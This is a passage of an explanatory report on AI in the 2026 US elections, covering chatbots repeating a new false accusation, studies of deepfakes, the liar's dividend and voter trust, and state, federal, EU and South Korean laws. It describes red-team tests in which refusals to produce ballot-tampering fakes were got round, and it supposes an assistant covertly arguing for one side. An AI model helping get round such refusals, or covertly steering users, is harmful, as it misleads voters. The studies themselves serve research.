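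Anthropic's figures have a similar gap, because they record what people asked and not how they voted. They also cover only one company's users, who may differ from ChatGPT's. The nearest evidence on effects comes from the trial of a neutral guide in California and Texas, in which users chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. The guide was intended to do this, and the result is also evidence that people act on what a chatbot tells them about a ballot.

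### Writing for the chatbots

Campaigns have noticed that voters are asking chatbots about elections. To answer a question about a current race, a chatbot usually searches the web and combines some of the pages it finds into a reply, so a candidate who changes those pages can change the reply. WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, reports that campaigns were expanding their policy pages from brief summaries into detailed positions and adding questions and answers, and that this wording then appeared in chatbots' answers.

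A campaign that publishes a fuller account of its policies is not being dishonest, and voters may end up better informed. But someone reading a campaign website knows whose view it is, while the same sentences in a chatbot's answer can look like an independent summary, particularly if the user does not open the links.

This should matter most in small races. A chatbot that looks up a Senate candidate will find hundreds of news articles, but a county judge candidate's own website may be most of what exists about them. It is unclear how many answers campaigns have altered this way, or whether any voters changed their minds as a result. An outsider could measure the effect on answers by asking several chatbots the same questions before and after a campaign rewrites its site.

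### The October video about James Talarico

People who spread falsehoods can benefit from the same process. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video posted online falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. It was unrelated to the Republican committee's deepfake of Talarico reading out old posts. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the video was probably AI-generated and drew more than 850,000 viewers within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

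The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, also repeated it, citing sources that did not mention the matter.

Brandt attributes the failure to what researchers call a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. Within hours of the video's release, the false story was nearly all that users could find, because news organisations had not had time to investigate and rebut it. Search engines had the same weakness in the previous decade, when they returned Russian propaganda on subjects that few reliable sources had covered. But a search engine lists sources that the user can judge, while a chatbot may present the claim in its own words.

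In this case the video and the text worked together. A viewer who noticed something odd about the face or voice might well have asked a chatbot whether the story was true. The answer would have had none of the video's flaws, come from a tool the viewer used every day, and appeared to be a second source. An experiment that shows each participant only a deepfake or only a text would not measure this combined effect.

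Brandt goes further and argues that the chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. The published evidence doesn't support that. NewsGuard's test shows what the chatbots would tell someone who asked, but not how many people asked, and someone who asks whether Talarico has been accused of abuse has probably already heard the rumour. The chatbots more likely made the story more credible to people who knew it than spread it to people who didn't. The 850,000 figure may also be a count of views, which would include repeat views and viewers outside Texas. Talarico won two weeks later, though the video may have lost him some votes.

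### The Brennan Center's tests

The Talarico answers look surprising beside a larger set of tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, in which six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the tests, which ran from February to August 2026, with more in October. The researchers used the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results to put the false claims to the chatbots, for instance that voting machines are rigged or that noncitizens vote in large numbers.

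They did make smaller mistakes. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude rejected the idea and explained the checks that make it implausible. But it said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, and no state requires observers to be there.

The difference is probably due to the age of the falsehoods. Courts, officials and journalists have rebutted the claims about voting machines for years, so the chatbots had plenty of reliable material to draw on. The accusation against Talarico was less than a day old. Chatbots therefore seem fairly safe on old conspiracy theories but unreliable on new ones, which is a serious weakness in the last days of a campaign.

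The same companies' protections were much weaker for images, audio and video. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes. The fakes included a picture of a person pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. When the researchers gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, it did.

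By October some tools had become stricter and others more permissive. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to requests about election fraud, but now it produced cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta's chatbot made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

The researchers also asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated. They failed again in a follow-up test after a California law began requiring companies to offer detection tools. A voter who uses a chatbot to check a suspicious clip may be misinformed about both the clip and the story in it.

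These tests show what the tools can do when someone tries to misuse them, not how often anyone does. In Anthropic's October sample, requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or at most five in the whole sample. That figure covers only requests the company recognised as violations, and a propagandist's request for help polishing an article would be hard to identify as one.

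### Why AI-written text is hard to detect and count

A viral clip stays largely the same as it spreads, so platforms can match copies and add up their views, and a journalist can show it to an expert or to the person it depicts. An LLM can write the same argument in a thousand ways, so that nobody sees the same text twice and each version looks like one person's opinion.

Readers are little help in identifying AI-written text. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, nearly all participants thought the AI messages were written by people, and the models used are now years out of date. An AI-written article may also contain nothing that anyone needs to deny, whereas the person depicted in a deepfake will usually say that it's false.

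Even software that detected AI-written text perfectly would not be enough to identify influence operations, because so many people use LLMs for innocent reasons. Suppose an influence operation wrote 500 posts about an election with an LLM, and ordinary people used one to tidy up or translate 20,000 others. A perfect detector would flag all 20,500 posts, and only 2.4% of those would belong to the operation. A synthetic recording of a candidate is suspicious in itself, but the use of AI to write a post is almost no evidence of who wrote it or why.

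Investigators therefore depend on evidence from outside the text, such as an account's location or coordinated posting. OpenAI can see what its users type, and Linvill told NPR that the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. An operation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers leaves no such record with an AI company. The cases that become public therefore likely involve operators who were careless or chose a commercial service, and the published total is a minimum.

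Campaigns are also reluctant to disclose AI texting. Vendors told NPR that their clients wanted to protect their methods and couldn't predict how voters would react. A campaign that broadcasts an AI-made advertisement cannot keep it secret in the same way. When a database lists many deepfakes and few cases of AI-written text, part of the gap exists because deepfakes are easier for researchers to find.

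### Should a large effect be visible by now?

All this could be an excuse for believing in an effect that doesn't exist. In November 2026 Tadepalli argued on LessWrong, an online forum, that if AI persuasion were strong, its effects should be visible by now. LLMs had already persuaded people in experiments before several of the national elections described above, but AI-written text is not known to have decided any of those elections.

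The strength of this argument depends on the size of the effect. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AI text moved 5% of votes or none. A 5% shift would probably produce a result that polls and past voting could not explain, so there might be only a 10% chance of missing it. Finding nothing should then lower the probability of a 5% shift from 50% to about 9%. But a 0.2% shift would go unnoticed perhaps 95% of the time, so finding nothing should lower its probability only from 50% to about 49%.

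The detection rates in this example are guesses, but the difference between the two cases does not depend much on them. Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to reject the idea that LLMs are already swinging elections by several points. It has almost no bearing on effects as small as those in the field evidence, which implies that conversations with a campaign's chatbot changed less than 0.1% of votes, even on an obscure ballot measure.

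The behaviour of campaigns and vendors gives the argument some further support. A texting company that could prove it had changed many votes would have good reason to say so, and campaigns would be spending far more on its service. But the vendors who spoke to reporters talked about replies and long conversations. This evidence is weaker than it would be for an ordinary product, because a vendor would need an expensive experiment to learn whether its texts changed votes.

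A slow effect through general chatbots is the hardest to rule out. If a widely used assistant leaned slightly towards one side, the result would appear in polls as a gradual change in public opinion, and there would be no similar group of voters without access to AI for comparison. The eight-week stealth experiment makes a large effect unlikely when an assistant raises the subject itself. It is weaker evidence about people who ask for help with a ballot measure on the morning they vote. So far, the evidence on those voters covers only what they asked.

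## Surveys and experiments on doubt and trust in elections

Synthetic media could harm an election without changing how anyone votes, by leading people to doubt genuine evidence or the result itself. In Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026), Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, says he worries less about people falling for fakes than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. A separate harm is damage to a politician's reputation, which *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) also found can persist even when people don't believe the fake.

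A voter who learns that a convincing video was fake may become less sure about other videos, including genuine ones. Checking everything is tiring, so the voter may start to assume that a clip is fake until someone proves otherwise. A politician caught on camera can then call the recording a deepfake, which gives some people who would have believed the recording a reason to doubt it. Someone who no longer trusts recordings may also reject the footage and news reports that show an election was honest. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, describe a similar spiral from uncertainty to distrust to cynicism, which makes people careless about what they share.

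People have already dismissed real footage as fake. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of cheerleaders vaping, but forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer admitted to relying on his "naked eye". In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and a claim that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup.

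### From one fake to general suspicion

Vaccari and Chadwick tested the early steps with a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump crudely, before the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. They showed 2,005 British adults a four-second clip of the insult, a 26-second version or the full video with the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

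About 15% and 16% of those who saw the shortened versions said yes, compared with 17% of those who saw the full video, so the deceptive clips did not mislead more people. But they left more people unsure, with 35% of those who saw the shorter clip and 37% of those who saw the longer one answering "I don't know", compared with 28% for the full video. Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, adds that unsure participants trusted news on social media less, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier trust.

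The effect on trust was tiny, however. The deceptive clips made about 8.5 more people in every 100 unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point trust question, which implies an average fall of 0.015 points. The clips had no detectable effect on trust by any other route. The researchers randomised the videos but not the uncertainty, so unsure people may have differed from the others in ways that affected their trust. Every group saw a deepfake, so part of the gap between them could also exist because the full video reassured people.

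*After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2025) provides clearer evidence that learning one item is fake can make people trust other media less. In the experiment, 951 Germans received a genuine or fabricated item as audio, video or 360-degree video, and those given a fake were later told so. They then found audiovisual media in general less credible, whatever the format, while those given a genuine item did not change their views. Both groups became less confident that they could tell real media from fake.

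The reveal in the Obama video reduced uncertainty, whereas the reveal in the German study made people more suspicious. This is probably because Peele showed viewers the trick before they had time to rely on it, while the German participants learned that they had been fooled. If so, fact-checkers who expose one fake after another during a campaign could make voters more suspicious, even if every correction is accurate.

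### Warnings about deepfakes

News coverage of fakes can also make people suspicious, even if they never see one. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) searched five popular American news sites in 2021 and found 11,700 articles on deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger". They then ran two experiments on the effects of such warnings.

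In the first, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake of it, and half of each group first read a warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not help participants tell the two videos apart. It raised agreement that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording.

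The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. The share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points, so the warning, though true, left people worse informed about his record.

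The warning was alarmist and appeared directly above the clip, so a news report seen days earlier would probably have less effect. The content of the warning matters too. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips about specific visual flaws improved how well people identified fake images without reducing their trust in authentic ones. A researcher writing in the Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes.

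Tips on spotting synthetic media give people something to check, unlike general warnings, which give them a reason to doubt everything. But tips about visible flaws work only while the tools still produce those flaws, and participants in the study by Amacher and colleagues could rarely identify recent synthetic videos.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend in 2019, but politicians were already trying to benefit from it. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts confirmed that they were real.

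Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how well politicians can deflect a real scandal by calling it misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

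The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence in the two experiments that tested both formats.

| Scandal | "Hard to know what is true" | "My opponents did this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Video, February 2021 | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, November 2022 | no detectable effect | 0.14 |

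In the 2021 experiment, a single false denial substantially reduced opposition to a politician whose scandal was reported in text. Of the people who read only about the scandal, 44% said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. The denials worked on supporters of both parties, including the party opposing the politician.

Denials mostly failed against video, probably because people could see and hear the politician make the remark. The comparison with written stories is slightly uneven, because a politician could deny a story just by saying it was untrue, while denying a video meant claiming that somebody had made a deepfake, a bolder accusation.

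It is also unclear how much the dividend depends on AI. In one text experiment by Schiff and colleagues, the misinformation claim earned 0.10 SD more support than an apology. A plain denial fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. A politician might therefore do about as well by saying "I never said that", which needs no new technology. Plain denials may have become more effective because people know about fakes, but the experiment can't test that.

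When a fact-check rejected the politician's claim, the gain in support disappeared, although the gain in that experiment was already small. The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a liar's dividend for video as well. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more likely to think the video was manipulated.

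This doesn't directly contradict the American results, because the study compared the lie with an apology instead of silence. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it, so part of the gap may come from the apology lowering ratings. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Most participants were students who knew neither politician and could not vote for them. Adding a group whose politician stayed silent would separate the benefit of the lie from the harm done by the apology.

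The tactic may nonetheless be becoming more effective against video. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the share of American participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022, and the only positive result for video came in 2022. But the 2022 experiment also took place just after an election and recruited participants through a different survey company, either of which could explain the change.

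### Perceived fakes and confidence in elections

The experiments on deepfakes and false denials measured trust in news, videos or politicians. None measured whether people expected an accurate vote count, so the evidence on that comes from surveys.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, Rafferty (2026) reports that 43% of American voters said in October 2026 that AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign. This figure is hard to interpret because people who are still fooled cannot report it, and others may wrongly think that a genuine advertisement was fake. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, reports a national survey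 that found voters were uneasy about campaigns using AI where the public can see it. But people can dislike a campaign's methods without doubting the vote count.

For *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) surveyed 1,003 US adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, people who reported more frequent exposure to suspected synthetic campaign material had less confidence in the election. Confidence was not independently related to how much synthetic material people would tolerate from candidates. Tolerance was higher among people who distrusted professional news media and lower among those more familiar with technology.

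The link between perceived fakes and low confidence has at least three possible explanations. Seeing fakes may reduce confidence, low confidence may make people more likely to suspect fakes, or something else, such as following a politician who alleges fraud, may cause both. Each survey questioned people only once, so neither can show which came first. Finding the same pattern in both surveys makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't favor any of the three, because they all predict that pattern.

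An example shows how the second explanation could produce the result. Two voters each watch the same ten political clips, two of which are synthetic. One trusts the media and elections and suspects two clips, while the other trusts neither and suspects five. The second voter will report seeing more synthetic material and having less confidence in the election, although both saw the same clips.

Some of the experimental evidence fits this explanation. Nearly a quarter of the people who saw the genuine Romney clip without a warning thought it was a deepfake, so some reports of exposure to deepfakes must refer to real footage. The warning made people more suspicious, although they saw no more fakes. In the 2025 Canadian election, AI-made images drew only 0.5% of image views on X, so suspicion could easily exceed actual exposure.

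In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, people who already distrusted news on social media were no more likely than others to be unsure about the Obama clip. This is some evidence that distrust doesn't make people quicker to suspect fakes, but being unsure about a clip is not the same as thinking it is synthetic, and trust in social media news is not the same as confidence in elections. Distrustful people probably do report more fakes than they see, but that may not explain the whole correlation.

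Politics is a strong rival explanation for low confidence. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'*, report that the share of Democratic voters confident in an accurate count fell from 75% in 2022 to 55% in October 2026. Most Democratic voters called the president's attempts to influence elections a major problem. Republican voters' confidence rose slightly over the same period, even though synthetic media became much more common for everyone. If fakes were the main influence, confidence should have fallen in both parties, but such large partisan changes could easily hide a small effect.

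False claims of fraud can also spread without fabricated evidence. Raderstorf and Kaplan (2026), in *Donald Trump's midterm deception campaign is failing*, describe a poll of 806 voters taken after the president had repeatedly called American elections rigged. About one in five held election-denying beliefs.

Existing distrust could make a fake more harmful. *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (PBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans have little or no trust in federal government information about elections and politics. If a fabricated video of ballot tampering appeared on election night, many voters would doubt a federal denial, and some would doubt genuine footage of the count. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same voters throughout a campaign, or by showing randomly chosen participants a known fake and asking whether they expect an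 accurate count.

### Does AI-written text create the same doubt?

AI-written text probably causes less of this doubt at present. Recordings have long counted as evidence on their own, while readers have always had to decide whether to trust a text's source. Convincing fakes therefore weaken video as evidence more than they weaken writing. Experiments by Schiff and colleagues show that politicians could already benefit from denying written reports, and earlier studies found that general warnings about fake news made people disbelieve true headlines.

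AI-written text is also less likely to make people suspicious. The German experiment suggests that deception damages trust when people discover it, and the experiments by Bai and colleagues showed that readers seldom notice when an LLM wrote something.

If journalists revealed that a popular assistant had secretly argued for one side before an election, its users might doubt everything it had told them, including accurate information about how to vote. They would have to examine their past conversations rather than a clip, and could not easily tell which answers had been biased.

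LLMs may also make written evidence easier to deny. A politician faced with a leaked email can say that AI wrote it, and readers have no face or voice to help them judge the claim. Investigators would have to rely on server records or other recipients, which may take too long in the last week of a campaign.

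## What election laws and company rules cover

Election laws on AI mostly cover video, audio and pictures that could pass for real, and usually leave out AI-written articles and chatbot conversations. The exceptions come from older rules on phone calls and automated accounts, from the European Union (EU), and from the companies that build the models.

### State deepfake laws in the US

The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* listed 28 in January. California and Texas passed the first such laws in 2019, and most other states waited until 2024 or later.

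The NCSL counts 28 of the 31 states as requiring a disclosure, so a fabricated advertisement can run there if it carries one. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even with a disclosure. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states with bans, so the totals depend partly on how one reads each statute.

States require different kinds of disclosure. California requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains. Colorado also requires metadata, stored inside the file, that gives the tool used and the time of creation. That could help an investigator but not a viewer. Some states require a label whenever a campaign uses AI, and others only when the result would deceive a reasonable person. Many of the unlabelled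 advertisements that Wesleyan counted in the 2026 midterms may therefore have been legal.

Most states that set a time limit apply their laws only in the 90 days before an election. Texas uses 30 days, while Maryland's ban, which took effect in June 2026, applies all year. Many laws also exempt news organisations, online platforms and obvious satire.

### How the statutes define a deepfake

A group that wants voters to believe a candidate took a bribe could make a fake video, clone the candidate's voice, generate a photograph, publish an AI-written article or have a chatbot make the claim to voters.

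Texas's deepfake law covers only video, not audio, still images or text. The state's *Election Code* defines a "deep fake video" as a video, made with intent to deceive, that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. It is a crime to create one and have it distributed within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law doesn't seem to cover someone who only shares another person's fake, because the offence requires both creating the video and causing its release. It also doesn't seem to cover a video of an invented witness accusing a candidate, since the person on screen isn't real.

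Minnesota's law *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) defines a deepfake as a video, film, sound recording, electronic image or photograph so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. The definition also includes any "technological representation of speech or conduct" derived from one of these. A prosecutor might argue that this phrase covers a transcript of a fake recording, but it would be hard to apply it to an article that wasn't based on a recording.

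The Minnesota law doesn't mention AI. It covers fakes that depended mainly on technical means and not on a human impersonator, so it can apply to a cheapfake spliced together from old interviews. The law is in force in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting begins. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a state or local candidate who is convicted forfeits the nomination or office.

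The other states' laws have the same gap. Kuckuk (2025), in slides prepared for Vermont's legislature, summarised the media that state laws mention as audio, images and video. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* lists text among the outputs of generative AI that threaten elections, but the harm it then describes is a deepfake that falsely depicts a candidate's speech or actions. Hawaii's law had the broadest wording, "any information, including any video, image, or audio", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), but it applied only to advertisements that depicted an individual.

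A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 shows how hard it is to extend such a law to text. The bill would have replaced "deep fake video" with "artificially generated media", a term that included "written text". It would also have dropped the requirement that the material depict a real person, and covered anything made with generative AI "or other computer software" in order to deceive. A word processor is computer software, so the bill would have made it a crime to type a deceptive leaflet within 30 days of an election, but not to write one by hand. The current code doesn't include these changes.

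### Free-speech rulings against the laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech, including many false statements, and several courts have ruled against deepfake laws on that ground. The reasoning is clearest in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The order concerns AB 2839, a California law against deceptive "audio or visual media" that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. The law allowed anyone who received such material to sue. The plaintiffs were the satirical site The Babylon Bee and two humorists, including Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice.

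The court first found that the law favoured some viewpoints over others. The law would have banned a realistic fake of a candidate stealing money but allowed an equally deceptive fake of the same candidate rescuing a child, which could only help the candidate. It also set easier terms for candidates and broadcasters than for ordinary people. These distinctions triggered strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason to restrict speech and that no less restrictive method would work.

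The court accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes put them at risk, citing the New Hampshire calls as an example. But it found that California had not shown that milder methods would fail. Politicians can already sue for defamation, and fact-checkers and others can rebut a fake. The court suggested that California could instead limit the law to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or allow only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

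California argued that the law exempted satire, but the exemption covered only labeled satire. The court found that the required label would often fill the screen and wrote that it "would kill the joke". The court also found the law too vague, because the same clip can help or hurt a candidate depending on the viewer. For example, a fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else.

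Little of this reasoning depends on the medium, so a ban on deceptive AI-written text would probably face the same test. The narrower law the court suggested would be easier to extend to text, because a false claim that voting ends a day early is equally false in a video, a leaflet or a chatbot's reply.

The court barred California from enforcing the law against the named plaintiffs only. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) describes the law as permanently blocked, which is close to the practical effect, but anyone else would still have to raise the same objection, probably with success. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block election deepfakes. It failed for a different reason, because a federal statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

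Other laws have since faced the same objection. A federal judge ruled against Hawaii's in January 2026. *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* (Hansen) reports that in September another judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law. *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (Charles, 2026) describes that law as a ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements, so a law that requires a label instead of banning the content may still fail in court. Axios counted 29 state laws in effect in August, before the Montana ruling.

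### Minnesota's unresolved case

Minnesota's ban is stricter than most, but it remained in force for the 2026 midterms because no court had decided whether it was constitutional. Kohls challenged it with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted the Harris video without its parody label. The district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026).

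Franson, who had voted for the law, had waited 16 months to ask for the suspension. Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, and no reasonable person would mistake a labelled parody for a real recording. The same label gave him less protection in California, where the law specified the label's wording and size.

The appeals court did accept that Franson had something to fear, because without the label a reasonable person might believe the Harris video. A governor and a US senator had apparently thought it realistic.

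One dispute in the case was about AI-written text. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the plaintiffs, an expert statement the state submitted on the dangers of deepfakes cited an article that did not exist. The expert had used ChatGPT, which invented the reference, and the judge excluded the statement.

X is also suing over the Minnesota law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge rejected X's Section 230 argument but left the free-speech claim undecided. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, the state has asked the judge to dismiss X's revised lawsuit, arguing that the company hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution.

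### Federal rules on calls, texts and advertisements

Federal law restricts AI persuasion mainly in phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, shortly after the New Hampshire robocall, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A campaign therefore needs a person's consent before using an AI-generated voice to call their mobile phone. It can make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent, provided people can opt out.

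The ruling applies whether or not the voice imitates anybody, and whether or not the call is deceptive. It covers both a clone of a president's voice and an LLM that argues honestly in a generic voice, so it is one of the few American rules that apply to persuasive conversations. But it doesn't cover the same conversation by text message. The 1991 act does restrict texts from automatic dialling systems, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns usually text people from lists, so the restriction generally doesn't apply to them.

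Federal regulators have done less about advertisements. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules for AI, explaining that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used. That ban can cover text, but only when the sender pretends to be a rival campaign. The Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2024 that broadcasters disclose AI content in political advertisements. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide for advertisers, still described federal law as not regulating such advertisements.

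The best-known proposal in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban deceptive AI-generated audio and visual media about federal candidates. Like most of the state laws, it does not cover text. Axios reported in August 2026 that House Democrats planned to push for legislation on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won back the House.

### American rules that do reach text

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, covers text because it regulates the account, whatever medium it uses. The law forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so influence a vote or a sale. The operator can avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot.

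The law treats an account as a bot only if all or nearly all of its activity is automated, so it doesn't cover a person who pastes ChatGPT's arguments into their own account. It may also not cover a bot that hides what it is but argues truthfully, because the operator must intend to deceive people about the content as well as the bot's identity. The law applies to public-facing websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary text messages.

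Older election laws can also apply to AI-written text, because they regulate who is speaking or what they say. In Texas, political advertising that openly urges people to vote for or against someone must identify who paid for it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Flyers that cost less than $500 in total are exempt.

Texas also makes it a crime to misrepresent one's identity in a campaign communication with intent to influence an election. That law might cover an LLM that texts voters as an invented volunteer. But a state appeals court struck down a similar rule in the same chapter, against giving a false source for a campaign communication, on constitutional grounds in 2023, and the state's highest criminal court agreed to review the case, according to the National Law Review.

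Minnesota law bans knowingly spreading false information, in any medium, to keep people from voting. The law resembles the kind of narrow rule the California court recommended, but in August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative group, from it (Raw Story, *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court*, 2026). The law still applied to everyone else.

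### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rules for AI content. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains three duties that matter for elections:

- Companies that build chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The definition covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evident satire or art, a less intrusive notice is enough.
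- Anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that too, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

The exemption for human review is broad. A campaign worker who reads an LLM's leaflet before approving it probably qualifies. So does an editor who accepts an article from an invented author, as editors did with the Iranian operation's work, because the exemption depends on the review and not on who really submitted the article. The duty mainly affects sites that publish AI text automatically.

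Article 50 would require a campaign's texting bot to make clear that it is an AI, but it doesn't limit what the bot argues. An assistant that covertly persuades its users doesn't breach this duty, because they already know they are talking to a machine.

Another part of the act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which means their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. It exempts tools that only help a campaign organise its work. These requirements were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027. They also gave companies more time to add machine-readable marks to the output of generators already on the market.

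The EU's regulation on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, applies to paid political messages in any medium. It requires a label that identifies the sponsor and limits microtargeting. An advertiser can use personal data to target or deliver an online political advertisement only if the person provided the data directly and gave explicit, separate consent for this purpose. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, is illegal even with consent. This ban would cover several of the ten attributes that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4.

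The regulation doesn't apply these limits to messages a party sends to its own members, and it doesn't restrict an LLM from adapting its arguments to what a voter says in conversation. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took full effect, so the regulation has limited political advertising more than its text requires.

South Korea has gone furthest in restricting synthetic media. Since January 2024, its election law has banned campaigning in the 90 days before a vote with AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality. The ban applies even if the material is labeled or the depicted candidate consents, so candidates can't use realistic deepfakes of themselves. Earlier in a campaign, such material is legal if labeled. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $35,000). The ban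 doesn't cover AI-written speeches, posts or messages.

### Company rules

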